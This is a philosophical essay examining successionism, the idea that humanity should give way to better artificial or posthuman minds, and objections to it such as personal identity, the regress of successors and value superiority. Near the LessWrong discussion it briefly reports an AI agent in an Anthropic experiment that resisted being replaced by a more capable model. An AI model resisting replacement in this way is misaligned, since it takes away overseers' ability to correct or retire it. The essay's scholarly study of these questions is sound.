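Successionists can avoid Bostrom's objection by rejecting killing. Shiller rules out both force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the last, or one generation could have no children. Children who are never conceived are not victims, so any objection has to concern people who are alive.

In an ordinary childless world, the last people would have nobody to grow their food or nurse them in old age. Shiller answers that the last humans would instead have their "artificial progeny" for company, and presumably the progeny could also nurse them. That would deal with the practical problem and perhaps the loneliness.

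The argument doesn't deal with the wish to have children. According to premise 5, we would give up fairly little, and someone who never wanted a family might give up nothing. But for a couple who have spent years on fertility treatment, few requests could be worse. Shiller suggests that our children could be artificial. Some couples might be as happy with this as adoptive parents are with their children, but we can't assume that all would be.

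Nearly everyone would also have to agree. Suppose 99% of the world's eight billion people chose to have no children, and the other 1% kept having three children per couple. These 80 million people would grow in number by half each generation, and after twelve generations, or three to four centuries, there would be more than eight billion people again. A small minority could prevent extinction, and a successionist could stop them only with the force that Shiller rules out.

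Rueda, who ends up finding his own principle unattractive, raises a related objection to it. A transition to posthumanity would need the whole species to cooperate, and large parts of the population would probably refuse. The result would then not be the complete replacement that the principle envisages.

Suppose, though, that everyone did agree to humanity's replacement. On a strict person-affecting view, their choice would harm nobody and the successors' arrival would benefit nobody, so only the last humans' preferences would matter. On an impersonal view, the world might still lose something of value.

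Shiller treats this as an objection about diversity. We protect giant pandas and blue whales even if their lives are less valuable than ours, so perhaps someone should protect humans for the same reason. He replies that designers could create more variety with the same resources, and that humans have been disastrous for the variety of other species. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings who are worse off just to make the world more diverse.

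The reply about fairness is weak. A woman who expects her daughter to have a good life doesn't treat her unfairly by having her, even if some happier being exists elsewhere. The reply about variety is better, but only if variety just means the number of different kinds of things. Someone who wants human music to survive won't be satisfied with more kinds of other music. That person is attached to particular things that already exist, and Shiller thinks no weighty justification for preferring humans can be found.

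### Becoming posthuman or being followed by posthumans

These objections would matter much less if present humans could become the better minds, because nobody would have to be replaced. The difficulty is whether someone changed that much would still be the same person. Bostrom compares this with an old problem about heaven. Some Christians believe that souls lose many of their earthly attributes when they are purified, and a sceptic may doubt that whoever arrives in heaven is the person who died.

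Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, makes this doubt more precise. He discusses people who hope to replace their whole nervous system with electronics, for instance by "uploading" their minds to a computer. He supposes that the technology works and produces a conscious person, and asks whether that person would be you.

Weir takes two views of identity from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On the intuitive view, whether someone is the same person always has a yes-or-no answer, which depends on some fact beyond their body, memories and character, such as where their soul is. On the revisionary view, there is no such further fact. Being the same person consists only in continuity of mind or body, much as being the same nation consists in continuity of territory, population and culture. Once you know everything that changed in England in 1066 and everything that didn't,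 there may be nothing left to find out about whether it was still the same nation.

If surgeons replaced half your brain with powerful circuits, someone would wake up with the remaining half and many of your traits. Before the operation, you would surely feel that either you would wake up or somebody else would. On the revisionary view, whether that person is you may just be a question about how to use the word "you".

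The revisionary view has another odd result. Suppose a technician copies your mind onto a computer with all the continuity needed for the upload to be you. Now suppose she also makes a second copy. The two uploads can't both be you, because they are two different individuals, and neither has a better claim, so neither is you. Yet the first upload is exactly as it would have been without the second. Parfit thought it would be absurd to welcome the single upload and dread the double one, and he concluded that survival in the strict sense isn't what matters. It makes sense to care that somebody will have your memories and carry out your plans, but you should care less than people usually care about their own future, and less still as your psychological connections to that person get weaker.

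According to Weir, this leaves transhumanists with a dilemma. To explain why uploading would preserve you, they rely on the revisionary view, on which a person is a pattern that can move to a new machine. But they want to become posthuman so that *they* can enjoy a long and wonderful life, which makes sense only on the intuitive view. They can keep the revisionary view and explain why we should want to survive this way, or keep the intuitive view and explain why we should expect to survive uploading. Otherwise they need a reason for making posthumans that doesn't involve our own survival.

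The step most open to doubt is Parfit's claim that identity doesn't matter if it is nothing over and above continuity. A friendship is nothing over and above shared history, habits and affection, yet it matters a great deal. Weir thinks the main attempts to resist Parfit either fail or are no use to transhumanists. The friendship example doesn't solve the problem of the two uploads, but it does suggest that we needn't believe in souls to care a lot about continuing to exist.

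If Parfit is right, the difference between transformation and replacement is a matter of degree. An upload with most of your memories would replace you more than growing older does, but less than a mind built from scratch would. Stranger mental states would probably leave less continuity, so humans may be least able to survive the changes that successionists find most exciting.

The same problem affects hopes of merging with machines. In 2017 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans could either create digital intelligence and then fade away or work out how to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* replies that uploaded humans would be so different from biological ones that we would class them as a new species. If so, merging might be hard to distinguish from humans fading away, which it was meant to prevent.

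*Why I Am Not a Successionist* uses descent to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable replacement. It compares our evolution from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them) with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Most people will find the llama story worse. No individual ape survives in either story, but in the first the apes have descendants, and an impersonal view gives descent no value in itself.

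### Successors as a last resort

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça proposed in 2024 that we prepare artificial successors as an insurance policy. If runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic were about to kill everyone, AI successors could carry on some of what we value. They regard human extinction as a tragedy, so they don't accept step 5. They compare a world of successors with a world with nobody in it, so the successors needn't be better than us. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* similarly allows that a worthy successor is worth attempting if extinction is almost inevitable.

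Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), first asks whether the money and effort needed to create successors would be better spent on preventing extinction. Successors might also fail as insurance when we needed them, because if the threat came from a rogue superintelligence, it could interfere with the plan to create them. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might be ready in time to resist it. But Erler points out that any friendly AI able to protect the successors from the rogue system should also be able to protect us.

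Erler doesn't think this settles the matter, because prevention may fail however hard we try, and it could be irresponsible to have no plan for that. He worries more about what the plan would save, because Lavazza and Vilaça seem to allow that the successors might have no conscious experience. He grants that, on some disputed assumptions, we could survive as such beings. If being you consists in a chain of connected beliefs, desires and memories, and a machine can have these without feeling anything, you might outlive humanity as an unconscious machine.

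Erler doubts that achievement without consciousness would be worth much. Suppose you could live many extra years in a condition like sleepwalking. You might become a superb pianist or finish an ambitious novel, but you would never be aware of it, and no conscious being would hear the music or read the book. Erler thinks few of us would want those years. A planet of unconscious machines making constant progress in chess, science and art seems empty for the same reason.

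So he concludes that the plan would be much more attractive with conscious successors, which is also Rees's condition for stepping aside. In the insurance case, consciousness matters much more than superiority. If the alternative is nobody, successors with lives as good as ours would be well worth having, and successors with somewhat worse lives might be too. Once humans have a good chance of surviving, this reason for successors disappears, and a successionist must again argue that the successors would be better.

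### Whether better minds need humans to be gone

A comment under *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines a forest much nicer than any natural one. The trees grow handholds for climbing, fireflies and glowing mushrooms light the paths at night, and there are no mosquitoes. The commenter would love such a forest to exist but wouldn't want it to replace the forests we have. Someone could likewise welcome better minds without wanting them to replace humans. To get from step 4 to step 5, a successionist must show that a world of better minds would be worse with humans in it.

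Some simple ways of adding up welfare don't give that result. Suppose there are 10 billion posthumans whose lives are worth 1,000 each, and 1 billion humans whose lives are worth 100 each. If the humans take nothing from the posthumans, they raise the total from 10,000 billion to 10,100 billion. Someone who wants the greatest total should therefore prefer that the humans exist.

The average does fall, from 1,000 to about 918, so someone who wants the highest average would prefer a world without the humans. But few philosophers accept this way of ranking worlds, because it has strange consequences. It implies that a couple make the world worse by having a happy child if everyone else is happier still. It also implies that if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would improve the world.

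Human lives would lower the total if they were worse than nothing. Some antinatalists believe that being born is a harm, and Rueda notes that they could consistently reject human lives and welcome posthuman ones. But if human lives were that bad, we would have a reason to stop having children whether or not better minds would replace us.

Most successionists should therefore rely on competition for resources, as Shiller does. This competition could be real on Earth, because humans use a lot of land and artificial minds would give off heat. Waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm the planet by about 0.7°C, so a very large artificial population might be hard for humans to live beside.

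If successors can leave the Earth, the conflict nearly disappears. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ of them, less than one part in two billion. Successors could leave us the planet and all its sunlight and still have almost everything the solar system offers. They might also have a selfish reason to do so. *Epistle to the Successor* suggests that a successor able to turn planets into computers should expect to learn much more than it knows now, so it would be wise to keep humanity in case it later discovers a reason to want us.

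A strict maximiser would reply that one part in two billion is still something, and that posthumans could make better use of it. This reply succeeds if we must always bring about the best outcome, however small the gain and whoever has to make the sacrifice. The same rule would require you to give up your home if a happier family would enjoy it slightly more. Most people think a person may keep some things even when others could get more out of them.

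Humans might also endanger their successors, but the further above us they were, the less they would have to fear from us, just as we have nothing to fear from horseshoe crabs. Successors close enough to our level to be at risk could need protection from us, but they would also be less of an improvement, and protecting them wouldn't normally require us to disappear.

Shiller says it would fit the spirit of his proposal to keep a "token number" of humans in small communities for the sake of diversity, while most resources went to artificial creatures. So even if all his premises are true, they support only reducing humanity to a much smaller population, and he needs a further argument to show that the last small community should disappear too.

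## The regress objection

Even if a successionist could fill every gap in the argument for replacing humans, the regress objection would still apply to the successors. The objection doesn't seem to have a standard published form, so the following version is a reconstruction:

- Premise A: for every kind of mind, there is a possible better kind that it cannot imagine.
- Premise B: where that is so, there is reason to replace the first kind with the second.
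- Conclusion: there is reason to replace every kind of mind, so no kind is ever exempt.

The successionist's argument for replacing humans relies on premise B, but not on premise A, which the objector adds. A successionist has to believe that there could be better minds than ours, but doesn't have to believe that for every possible mind there could be a better one.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but how bad it is depends on how strong the reason is. If other reasons can outweigh it, the conclusion is mild. There may always be some reason to prefer a better mind. But then the successionist hasn't shown that humans should give way either. To reach step 5, premise B must give a decisive reason. The successors will then have a decisive reason to give way too, unless the gap above them is much smaller than the gap above us.

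A merely possible mind can't replace anybody, so the reason to replace one kind of mind with a better kind takes effect only once someone can make the better one. Until then, every kind of mind may last for years, but it never gains a right not to be replaced.

### Slippery slopes and utility monsters

Someone making a slippery slope argument claims that one step will lead to others, and that the last will be terrible. A father argues this way if he refuses to let his daughter skip one piano lesson because he thinks she will end up quitting. His argument depends on a prediction, and she can answer it by showing that she has skipped lessons before and always gone back.

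The regress objection would apply even if the successors never built anything better, because we could still ask what reason they would have to refuse to give way that we don't have now. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, instead discusses a predicted series in which each generation of machines creates more intelligent machines, an idea he traces to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Whether such a series will happen and whether there is a good reason for it are separate questions.

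The objection also resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster" case. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a being that gains far more happiness from whatever we give up than we lose by giving it up. A utilitarian apparently has to sacrifice everything to it, including us. Posthumans with wonderful lives would closely resemble this monster, and both cases cast doubt on premise B. But Nozick's case needs only one monster, which could be the happiest being possible. The regress objection adds that we might then have to sacrifice the monster to another being that would gain even more happiness.

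Solving one problem may therefore not solve the other. If there were a best possible kind of mind, the regress would end there, but that mind could still be a utility monster. Limiting how much any being could demand from others would deal with the monster, but it wouldn't explain why successors should be exempt from giving way if humans aren't.

### Whether the conclusion is absurd

One way to use the objection is as a reductio, on the grounds that the premises imply the absurd conclusion that no mind is ever worth keeping.

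But the conclusion denies only that any kind of mind has a permanent claim to its place. A kind of mind could be enormously valuable and still be one that ought to be replaced, just as a world record in the 100 metres is worth setting even though somebody will eventually break it. The conclusion isn't contradictory, and a successionist who already thinks humans have no permanent claim may be happy to say the same of every other kind.

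The regress is more awkward for people who want the successors to stay. Faggella says worthy successors would deserve to steer the future, but under premise B they would have to give up that role as soon as something better came along.

The conclusion is also harder to accept if better minds arrive quickly. Suppose the first successors last 100 years before they can build a better kind, and each later kind lasts half as long as the one before it. The second kind lasts 50 years, the third 25, and the tenth about ten weeks. A successionist could reply that later minds might also be faster. A mind that thought a thousand times as fast as ours might experience ten weeks as nearly 200 years. But unless the minds' speed kept doubling too, each new kind would eventually experience less time than the one before. The twentieth kind would last less than two hours, which at a thousand times our speed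 would feel like about ten weeks.

Physical limits would presumably slow such a series down. The successionist could also say that each kind of mind should last for a reasonable time before it gives way. But this would let some minds delay giving way even though a better kind was available, and humans could ask for the same delay.

### Goods that are always handed on

The objection can also mean that the good the successionist promises never arrives, because each kind of mind has to pass it on to the next. Whether this complaint is fair depends on what is wrong with an endless series.

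There is often nothing wrong with an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the counting numbers, each of which is followed by another. Hardly anyone minds that they never end. The claim that every event is caused by an earlier one produces a similar series, but this one is troubling because we have good evidence that time began a finite number of years ago. Philosophers call a regress vicious if it gives us a reason to reject the theory that leads to it, and benign if it doesn't.

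Premise A alone looks harmless. It implies that infinitely many kinds of mind are possible, and merely possible minds take up no space. An actual series of replacements would need time and materials, so it would probably end for reasons unrelated to anyone's merits.

The same encyclopedia entry has a story that fits the complaint better. Anne needs sugar, so she borrows a bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Each of them can say who their bag came from, but nobody in the series had sugar to begin with. Aristotle thought goods would have this problem if we wanted each thing only for the sake of something else. All desire would then be "futile and vain", so he concluded that we must want something for its own sake.

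Some praise for posthuman successors treats humans as valuable mainly for what they lead to. Matthews (2023) begins a chapter on posthumans in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction* with a passage by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke. "No individual exists for ever," Clarke wrote, "why should we expect our species to be immortal?" He then cites Nietzsche's image of man as a rope stretched across an abyss, from the animal to the superhuman, and says that this will have been a noble purpose to serve. But such a rope is useful because there is solid ground on the other side, and if premise A is true and the superhuman is also only a rope, nobody ever reaches that ground.

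A successionist can avoid this problem by saying that each kind of mind has a life that is good in itself. If posthumans feel some wonderful new joy for a million years, they have had that joy, whoever comes next. No life in the series then depends on a later one for its value, so the regress is harmless in this respect.

Having a reason for each replacement is still different from having a reason for the whole series. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Ricki Bliss makes a similar distinction about explanation. If everything depends on something else without end, we may be able to explain why each thing exists but not why anything exists at all. A woman who moves to a slightly better house every year may likewise have a good reason for each move, but so much moving could leave her worse off than if she had stayed in one of the earlier houses.

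The risk of failure also accumulates over a long series of replacements. Suppose each replacement has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, for instance because the successors turn out to have no experiences. The chance that 100 replacements all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 500 replacements it is less than 1%. If the risk never falls, an endless series is practically certain to fail at some point, and the earlier wonderful minds will already have been replaced.

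The risk might fall with each replacement, because better minds could be better at designing their successors. If it were 1% for the first replacement and halved each time, the total risk would stay below 2% however long the series ran. But under premise A, each kind has to choose a successor whose mental states it can't imagine, so it's hard to be confident that the risk would fall that fast.

*A case against successionism for galaxy brain Gavin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines "Ants 2.0", which are about as intelligent as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails to food, sting predators or look after their young. If these replaced all ordinary ants, they would soon die out, leaving no ants at all. The post suggests that an AI successor could similarly be far more intelligent than humans but lack some trait it needed to survive.

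The post also argues that humanity is more likely than AI to keep improving, because life has been improving itself since the primordial soup. This argument is weaker, since every extinct species shared that history. But the ant example does show that having better mental abilities is different from having a lasting future, and premise B mentions only mental abilities.

The post suggests that one trait an AI might lack is the right amount of stability. It could fall apart if it changed itself too eagerly, or get stuck forever if it was too cautious. A reply under the post mentions an AI agent in an Anthropic experiment that didn't want to be replaced, even by a more capable model with the same goals. A successor like that might end the series of successors by refusing to be replaced. It would then be standing in the way of better minds, as successionists say we are, and it might be much harder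 to argue with than we are.

### The demand for parity

A successor might have good reasons for refusing to give way. It might say that its life was already very good, that it wanted to go on living, that it had friends and unfinished work, or that it couldn't judge a supposed benefit it couldn't imagine. Humans can say the same now. On the parity version of the objection, if these reasons would excuse the successors, they must also excuse us.

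Parity only rules out exempting the successors without a reason that distinguishes them from us, so it doesn't imply that humans should stay. If two brothers have to get up equally early, their parents can't let only one of them stay up late, but they can send both to bed. Similarly, a successionist can consistently say that both humans and their successors should give way.

The successors can't be exempt merely because they are better than us. If being better than the previous kind were enough, humans would probably be exempt already, because we have mental abilities that earlier apes lacked. The successors would need to have crossed some line that matters in itself and that humans haven't crossed.

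Being the best possible kind of mind would be a difference of the right sort, because Premise B wouldn't apply to a mind that nothing better could replace. But then the successionist should want humans to give way only to that mind, not to the first better one that engineers can build. If two kinds of mind are better than ours and the second is the best possible, the first is in the same position as we are.

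This makes parity the hardest version of the objection to answer. It applies as soon as one kind of mind better than the proposed successors is possible, whereas the other two versions concern what happens if the series goes on forever.

### Accepting the series

The successionist's best reply is to accept that the successors should give way too. On this view, no kind of mind has a permanent claim on the future. Each kind, starting with humans, lives well for a time and then makes room for something better. The reply is consistent, treats humans and successors alike, and works even if the series of successors never ends.

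Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) illustrates what such a history might look like. It follows eighteen human species over about two billion years, beginning with us. The Third Men build the Fourth Men, gigantic brains with hardly any body. The brains enslave their makers and eventually destroy them. But they come to realise that intellect alone can't tell them what is worth caring about, so they design the Fifth Men, who have bodies as well as powerful minds.

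The Fourth Men are a rare example of minds that discover their own limits and make successors for that reason, much as they should under premise B. Their own origin also shows how making successors can go wrong. The Third Men thought they were making something greater than themselves, and in one way they were, but the Fourth Men lacked much of what had made the Third Men's lives good.

Most of the other changes in the novel don't fit premise B. Some species die in disasters or degenerate, and after humans move to Neptune they spend a very long time as mere animals before intelligence returns. The Eighteenth Men, the most advanced species, are dying out because of a catastrophe in the sun, and no better species is ready to take over. They still think it was good to have been human. If they are right, the value of the series doesn't depend on it lasting forever, and a successionist who accepts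 the series should agree with them.

But this reply makes the successionist's proposal much less attractive. People who might give up their species for a permanent paradise may be less willing to give it up for the next stage in a sequence, especially if that stage will soon have to be replaced too. Every kind of mind in the sequence will also have its own last generation, with nobody to carry on its languages, jokes and family names. If the successors care about such things more deeply than we do, the loss will be greater each time.

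A designer could make successors that didn't mind being replaced in turn. But a being that is content for everything it loves to disappear may not love anything very much, in which case it lacks something that makes human lives good. Successors that do love things deeply will have the same objection to being replaced that we have.

A series of better minds needn't involve replacement. In Stapledon's later novel *Star Maker*, as Matthews describes it, minds develop separately on different planets and then join across enormous distances. Eventually a conscious individual can perceive what all the races in a system of worlds perceive. There may be no limit to how far such a mind could grow, and nobody has to disappear at any stage. Somebody who wants ever better minds could therefore hope for this kind of series and reject premise B.

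### One more step or every step

Successionists who don't want to accept the series can deny premise A. The usual evidence for premise A is an induction from simpler minds to ours, such as from turtles to apes to humans. Agar's case for a higher moral standing has a similar form.

This induction may support one more step, but it gives little support to an endless series. If a girl is taller at eight than at five, and taller again at eleven, she will probably be taller still at twelve, but nobody would conclude that she will grow forever.

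A long series of steps can be unlikely even if each step is likely. Suppose that whenever there is one better kind of mind, there is a 95% chance of another above it. The chance of fifty more steps is then 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and the chance that the steps never stop is zero. The chance of an endless series would be above zero if the probability of each further step approached 100% quickly enough, but we can't learn whether it does by comparing turtles, apes and humans.

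The order of the examples is also suspicious. Turtles, modern apes and humans are all alive today, and none of them evolved from another. Humans put themselves at the top by choosing to compare the things they are good at. Sea turtles find their way across oceans by sensing the Earth's magnetic field, which we can't do without a compass. A ranking that gave navigation more weight than grammar might put turtles above humans.

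Premise A also says that the better mind must be *unimaginable* to the one below it. Minds might keep improving without meeting this condition. For example, a mind that could alter itself freely might be able to imagine any experience it hadn't had. Better minds than this one could still exist, but the argument from unimaginable states would no longer apply.

So premise A is doubtful, but the successionist still faces the parity version of the objection, which doesn't depend on it. That version assumes only that a kind of mind better than the *proposed successors* is possible, and the induction supports this about as well as it supports the possibility of minds better than ours. McGinn thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if the series of minds ended with humans, and it would also be quite a coincidence if it ended with the first successors humans built.

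To avoid this, a successionist would have to show that the series continues at least one step beyond us but no further than our successors. The series might end there, but turtles and apes provide no evidence that it does.

### Apes and the argument run backwards

If premise B is a good principle now, it should also have been one in the past. A few million years ago, our ancestors were apes that couldn't imagine music, mathematics or a promise. According to premise B, there was reason for them to give way to us.

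Being glad that something happened doesn't mean that anyone ought to have brought it about, so our being glad to exist is no reason to agree. Suppose your mother met your father only because her first husband died young. You may be glad that you were born, but that gave nobody a reason to want her first husband dead.

Apes couldn't have considered the question, so we have to imagine a group of them who could. A visitor tells them that beings with much richer minds could take over their forests. She tries to describe a string quartet, which means nothing to them, and then describes the logging. They would have good reason to refuse, and they might refuse even if they believed her about the quartet. Our arrival has in fact been bad for the other great apes, and every species is endangered.

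A successionist could say that the apes would be judging from too narrow a point of view. That may be true, but our point of view is narrow too. We benefited, so our opinion that the apes should have welcomed us is not impartial.

It also matters which apes we mean. Our ancestors had us as descendants, whereas chimpanzees would just have lost their place. As in the story of the chimps and the llamas, we seem to care partly about whether the better minds are descendants, which isn't part of premise B.

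### Humans in the service of ants

The apes had no control over what came after them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow made humans do what the ants want, as the ants understand it. He tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans who serve the ants.

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. They never develop a theory of disease, so they have no idea what to do when the ants begin to die in large numbers. In another, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters near the colonies that they cover much of the land with anteater farms to have more to kill. Some of the later humans understand disease, but one group is allowed only to give the ants information, which the ants can't follow. Another is allowed only to take actions that ants would recognise, so it can steer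 an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal drug.

Giving the humans more freedom produces stranger results. In one memoir, they fill other planets with laboratories devoted to keeping safe the ants on Earth, who don't know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. It decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

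A successionist could easily use this story to argue that we would be wrong to keep far better minds in our service. Most readers will feel that the humans are wasting their lives, and may conclude that the ants should have let them go. But Conitzer says he argues neither for nor against freeing superintelligent AI. His subject is how hard it would be to give sensible instructions to a mind with options we couldn't have imagined. He also warns that readers may judge the story differently because the servants are human.

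Even if the servants ought to go free, that doesn't support premise B. A person can have a right to leave a job without having a right to the employer's house. The story seems to offer a choice between serving the ants and replacing them only because it leaves out coexistence. Real ants still exist, as do horseshoe crabs.

In a footnote near the end, Conitzer asks how far we would go if there were simply facts about right and wrong, and a superintelligent AI could discover them. If the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a society of a particular kind of lizard, would we be willing to let that happen? He leaves the question open.

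A committed successionist should presumably say yes, provided that the AI really had got the morality right. Others might take the AI's conclusion as evidence that it had got the morality wrong, or think that we could be entitled to refuse even if the lizards would make a better world. Premise B doesn't justify letting the lizards stay, either. If a mind better than theirs is possible, letting them stay will need a separate justification.

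## Whether value has a ceiling, and how to choose if it has none

Whether the series of replacements could end depends on how the possible kinds of mind compare in value. Premise A, that for every kind of mind there is a better one, is only one possibility. There might instead be a best kind, or several kinds that nothing surpasses. Even if minds could improve forever, the improvements might shrink until they hardly mattered.

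### How kinds of mind could compare

In the simplest case, one kind of mind is better than all the others. Premise B then gives a reason to replace every kind except the best, so the regress starts unless humans are the best kind. It ends when the best kind exists.

Several kinds might also be unsurpassed because nobody can rank them against each other. Suppose the Lovers feel deeper affection than any other mind can, and the Knowers understand more than any other mind. Neither kind seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, a tiny improvement to the Lovers, such as slightly sharper eyesight, would make them better than the Knowers, which is hard to believe. Premise B gives no reason to replace a kind of mind with one that isn't better, so the regress would end with whichever came first.

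If some kinds of being can't be ranked against each other, the regress might not start, because humans might already be one of the unsurpassed kinds. A being with all our mental states and a wonderful new one would probably be better than us. But a being that gained the new state by losing the capacity for friendship might be different from us without being better.

There is a similar dispute about human consciousness. Doctors often talk about "levels of consciousness", as if coma, sedation, dreaming and full wakefulness were points on one scale. In *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* (2016), Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued that these conditions differ in several ways, including what people can experience and how far they can use it to reason and act. Someone having a vivid dream may see a whole city without noticing that it makes no sense. A lightly sedated patient may see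 only a blurred ceiling but be able to answer the nurse, and it isn't clear which of the two is more conscious. Fazekas and Overgaard objected to the paper, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen replied later that year in *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard* (2016).

If human states of consciousness don't fit on one scale, possible minds as a whole probably don't either. Suppose minds differ in ten independent ways, and either of two minds is equally likely to rank higher in each. One will then rank higher in all ten in only about 1 in 500 pairs. But engineers wouldn't choose minds at random, and could try to add to what humans have without taking anything away. Variety also doesn't rule out an overall ranking of value. People can judge one house better than another even though houses differ in size, light and distance from the station.

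Minds could also improve forever without passing some limit. Chalmers describes a pattern like this in discussing how progress might slow in a series of ever more intelligent machines. A 10% increase in intelligence might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the value of minds rose this way, there would always be a better kind, but all the improvements together would add only about 21% to the value of the original kind.

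The regress would then start and never quite end, but it would become less important. Replacing a kind of mind does harm, such as the grief of its last generation. If that harm stays about the same each time, it will eventually be greater than everything left to gain. There will still be a reason to replace the latest kind, but the harm will outweigh it.

If value can rise without limit, the regress starts and doesn't end. However much is lost through replacement, some possible kind of mind is good enough to make up for it, although reaching that kind might mean skipping many others.

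Both patterns put minds in the same order. Four kinds worth 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 have the same ranking as four worth 1, 2, 4 and 8. Chalmers similarly points out that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. Premise A concerns only the order. To decide whether a replacement would do more good than harm, we would also have to know *how much* better the next kind is, and nobody knows how to measure that for states we can't imagine.

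### Kinds that outrank any amount of the kind below

We usually assume that enough of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, describe someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen. If we keep adding days to the Copenhagen trip, that person will probably switch. Philosophers call this the Archimedean property, after a similar fact about numbers: however small a positive number is, adding it to itself enough times gives a total larger than any other number you choose.

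Some goods may not work this way. Derek Parfit compared a "Century of Ecstasy" with a "Drab Eternity", in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Every day of the drab life is worth living, but he thought that no number of such days could be as good for him as the century. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish two versions of this idea. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. It is *weakly superior* if some large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

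If posthuman experience were strongly superior to human experience, a single posthuman minute would be better than everything humans have ever felt. Premise B would then be much harder to resist, because no number of human lives could outweigh one successor. But another kind of mind might be strongly superior to the posthumans, and then a minute of its experience would be worth more than their whole civilisation. That kind of mind might be surpassed in turn, and the regress would end only if there were a highest kind, which strong superiority doesn't guarantee.

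The usual examples don't show that anything is superior to human life. James Griffin, who also defended this view, suggested that fifty years at a very high level of well-being, with satisfying relationships, great beauty, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile and the chance to accomplish something, could outrank any number of years barely worth living. People can already have all of these goods, so his example supports the superiority of some human lives over others. It leaves open whether posthumans could have anything that outranks the best human lives in the same way.

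Strong superiority is also less dramatic than it sounds. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three kinds of object, which could also be three kinds of mind, X, Y and Z. One X is worth 5, one Y 3 and one Z 2. Each further mind of the same kind adds half as much value as the one before it, so the total for each kind approaches a limit.

| Kind | One | Two | Three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
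| X | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One X is better than any number of Zs, since the total value of the Zs never reaches 5. But three Ys are better than one X, and three Zs are better than one Y. So X is strongly superior to Z, even though X is not strongly superior to Y, nor Y to Z. In the same way, a series of improvements could lead to minds that outrank any number of us, even if each improvement looked modest.

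Weak superiority can't be spread out in this way. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first kind in a finite series is weakly superior to the last, at least one kind must be weakly superior to its neighbour. In the example, two Xs are better than any number of Ys, and two Ys are better than any number of Zs. The proof assumes that we can rank everything in the series, which we couldn't do if it contained the Lovers and the Knowers.

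This result is surprising because we could make each step in a series as small as we liked. Some people will conclude that superiority doesn't exist, since a tiny improvement shouldn't outrank any amount of what came before. Others will conclude that superiority doesn't require a huge difference in value, because one X is worth only two and a half times as much as one Z.

The example also depends on extra minds of the same kind adding less and less value. If every Z added 2, three of them would be worth more than one X. Without this assumption, strong superiority would require either that an X be infinitely better than a Z, or that value come in ranks, with no amount of a lower rank adding up to a higher one. Diminishing value is fairly plausible within one life, since another day of muzak may add very little after the first million, but it is much less plausible across people. If the third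 person in a world adds only a quarter as much value as the first, it seems to matter less whether the third person's life goes well, even though that life is no worse. A successionist who relies on superiority to show that posthumans outrank any number of humans has to accept this or explain how to avoid it.

### Arguments for and against a ceiling

In the fourth chapter of his *Monologion*, the eleventh-century monk Anselm of Canterbury argued that there must be a highest kind of being. He thought a human is better than a horse, and a horse is better than wood. If such grades went up forever, there would be no end to the number of different natures, which he thought only a fool could accept. He also argued that only one nature can be highest. If several were equally great, they would owe their greatness to one thing, which would have to be either a nature they all shared or something greater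 than any of them.

An endless number of natures seems less foolish if most of them are merely possible, as premise A allows. Anselm's argument for a single highest nature also depends on everything great being great for the same reason, but the Lovers and the Knowers are great for different reasons. And the highest nature he had in mind was God, whom nobody could build as a successor.

But his main argument is sound for any finite group of things. If a group is finite and "better than" never runs in a circle, the group has at least one member that no other member is better than. So we need to know whether the number of kinds of mind is finite.

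Any series of better and better minds that someone could actually make probably has an end, even if the list of possible minds does not. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of a given size, with a given amount of energy, can hold only so much information. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits, which allows for an enormous but finite number of different brains. If a mind's nature depends on its physical make-up, only finitely many kinds of mind could fit into that space. Larger minds would need more space and energy, and the part of the universe that we or our successors could ever reach seems to be limited too.

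Chalmers describes what could happen without such limits. In his example, machines take two years to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The next design takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so there would have been infinitely many generations by the end of four years. He says physics rules this out, but machines might still go far beyond us before they reached the limits. Like McGinn, he would find it surprising if the series happened to end with us.

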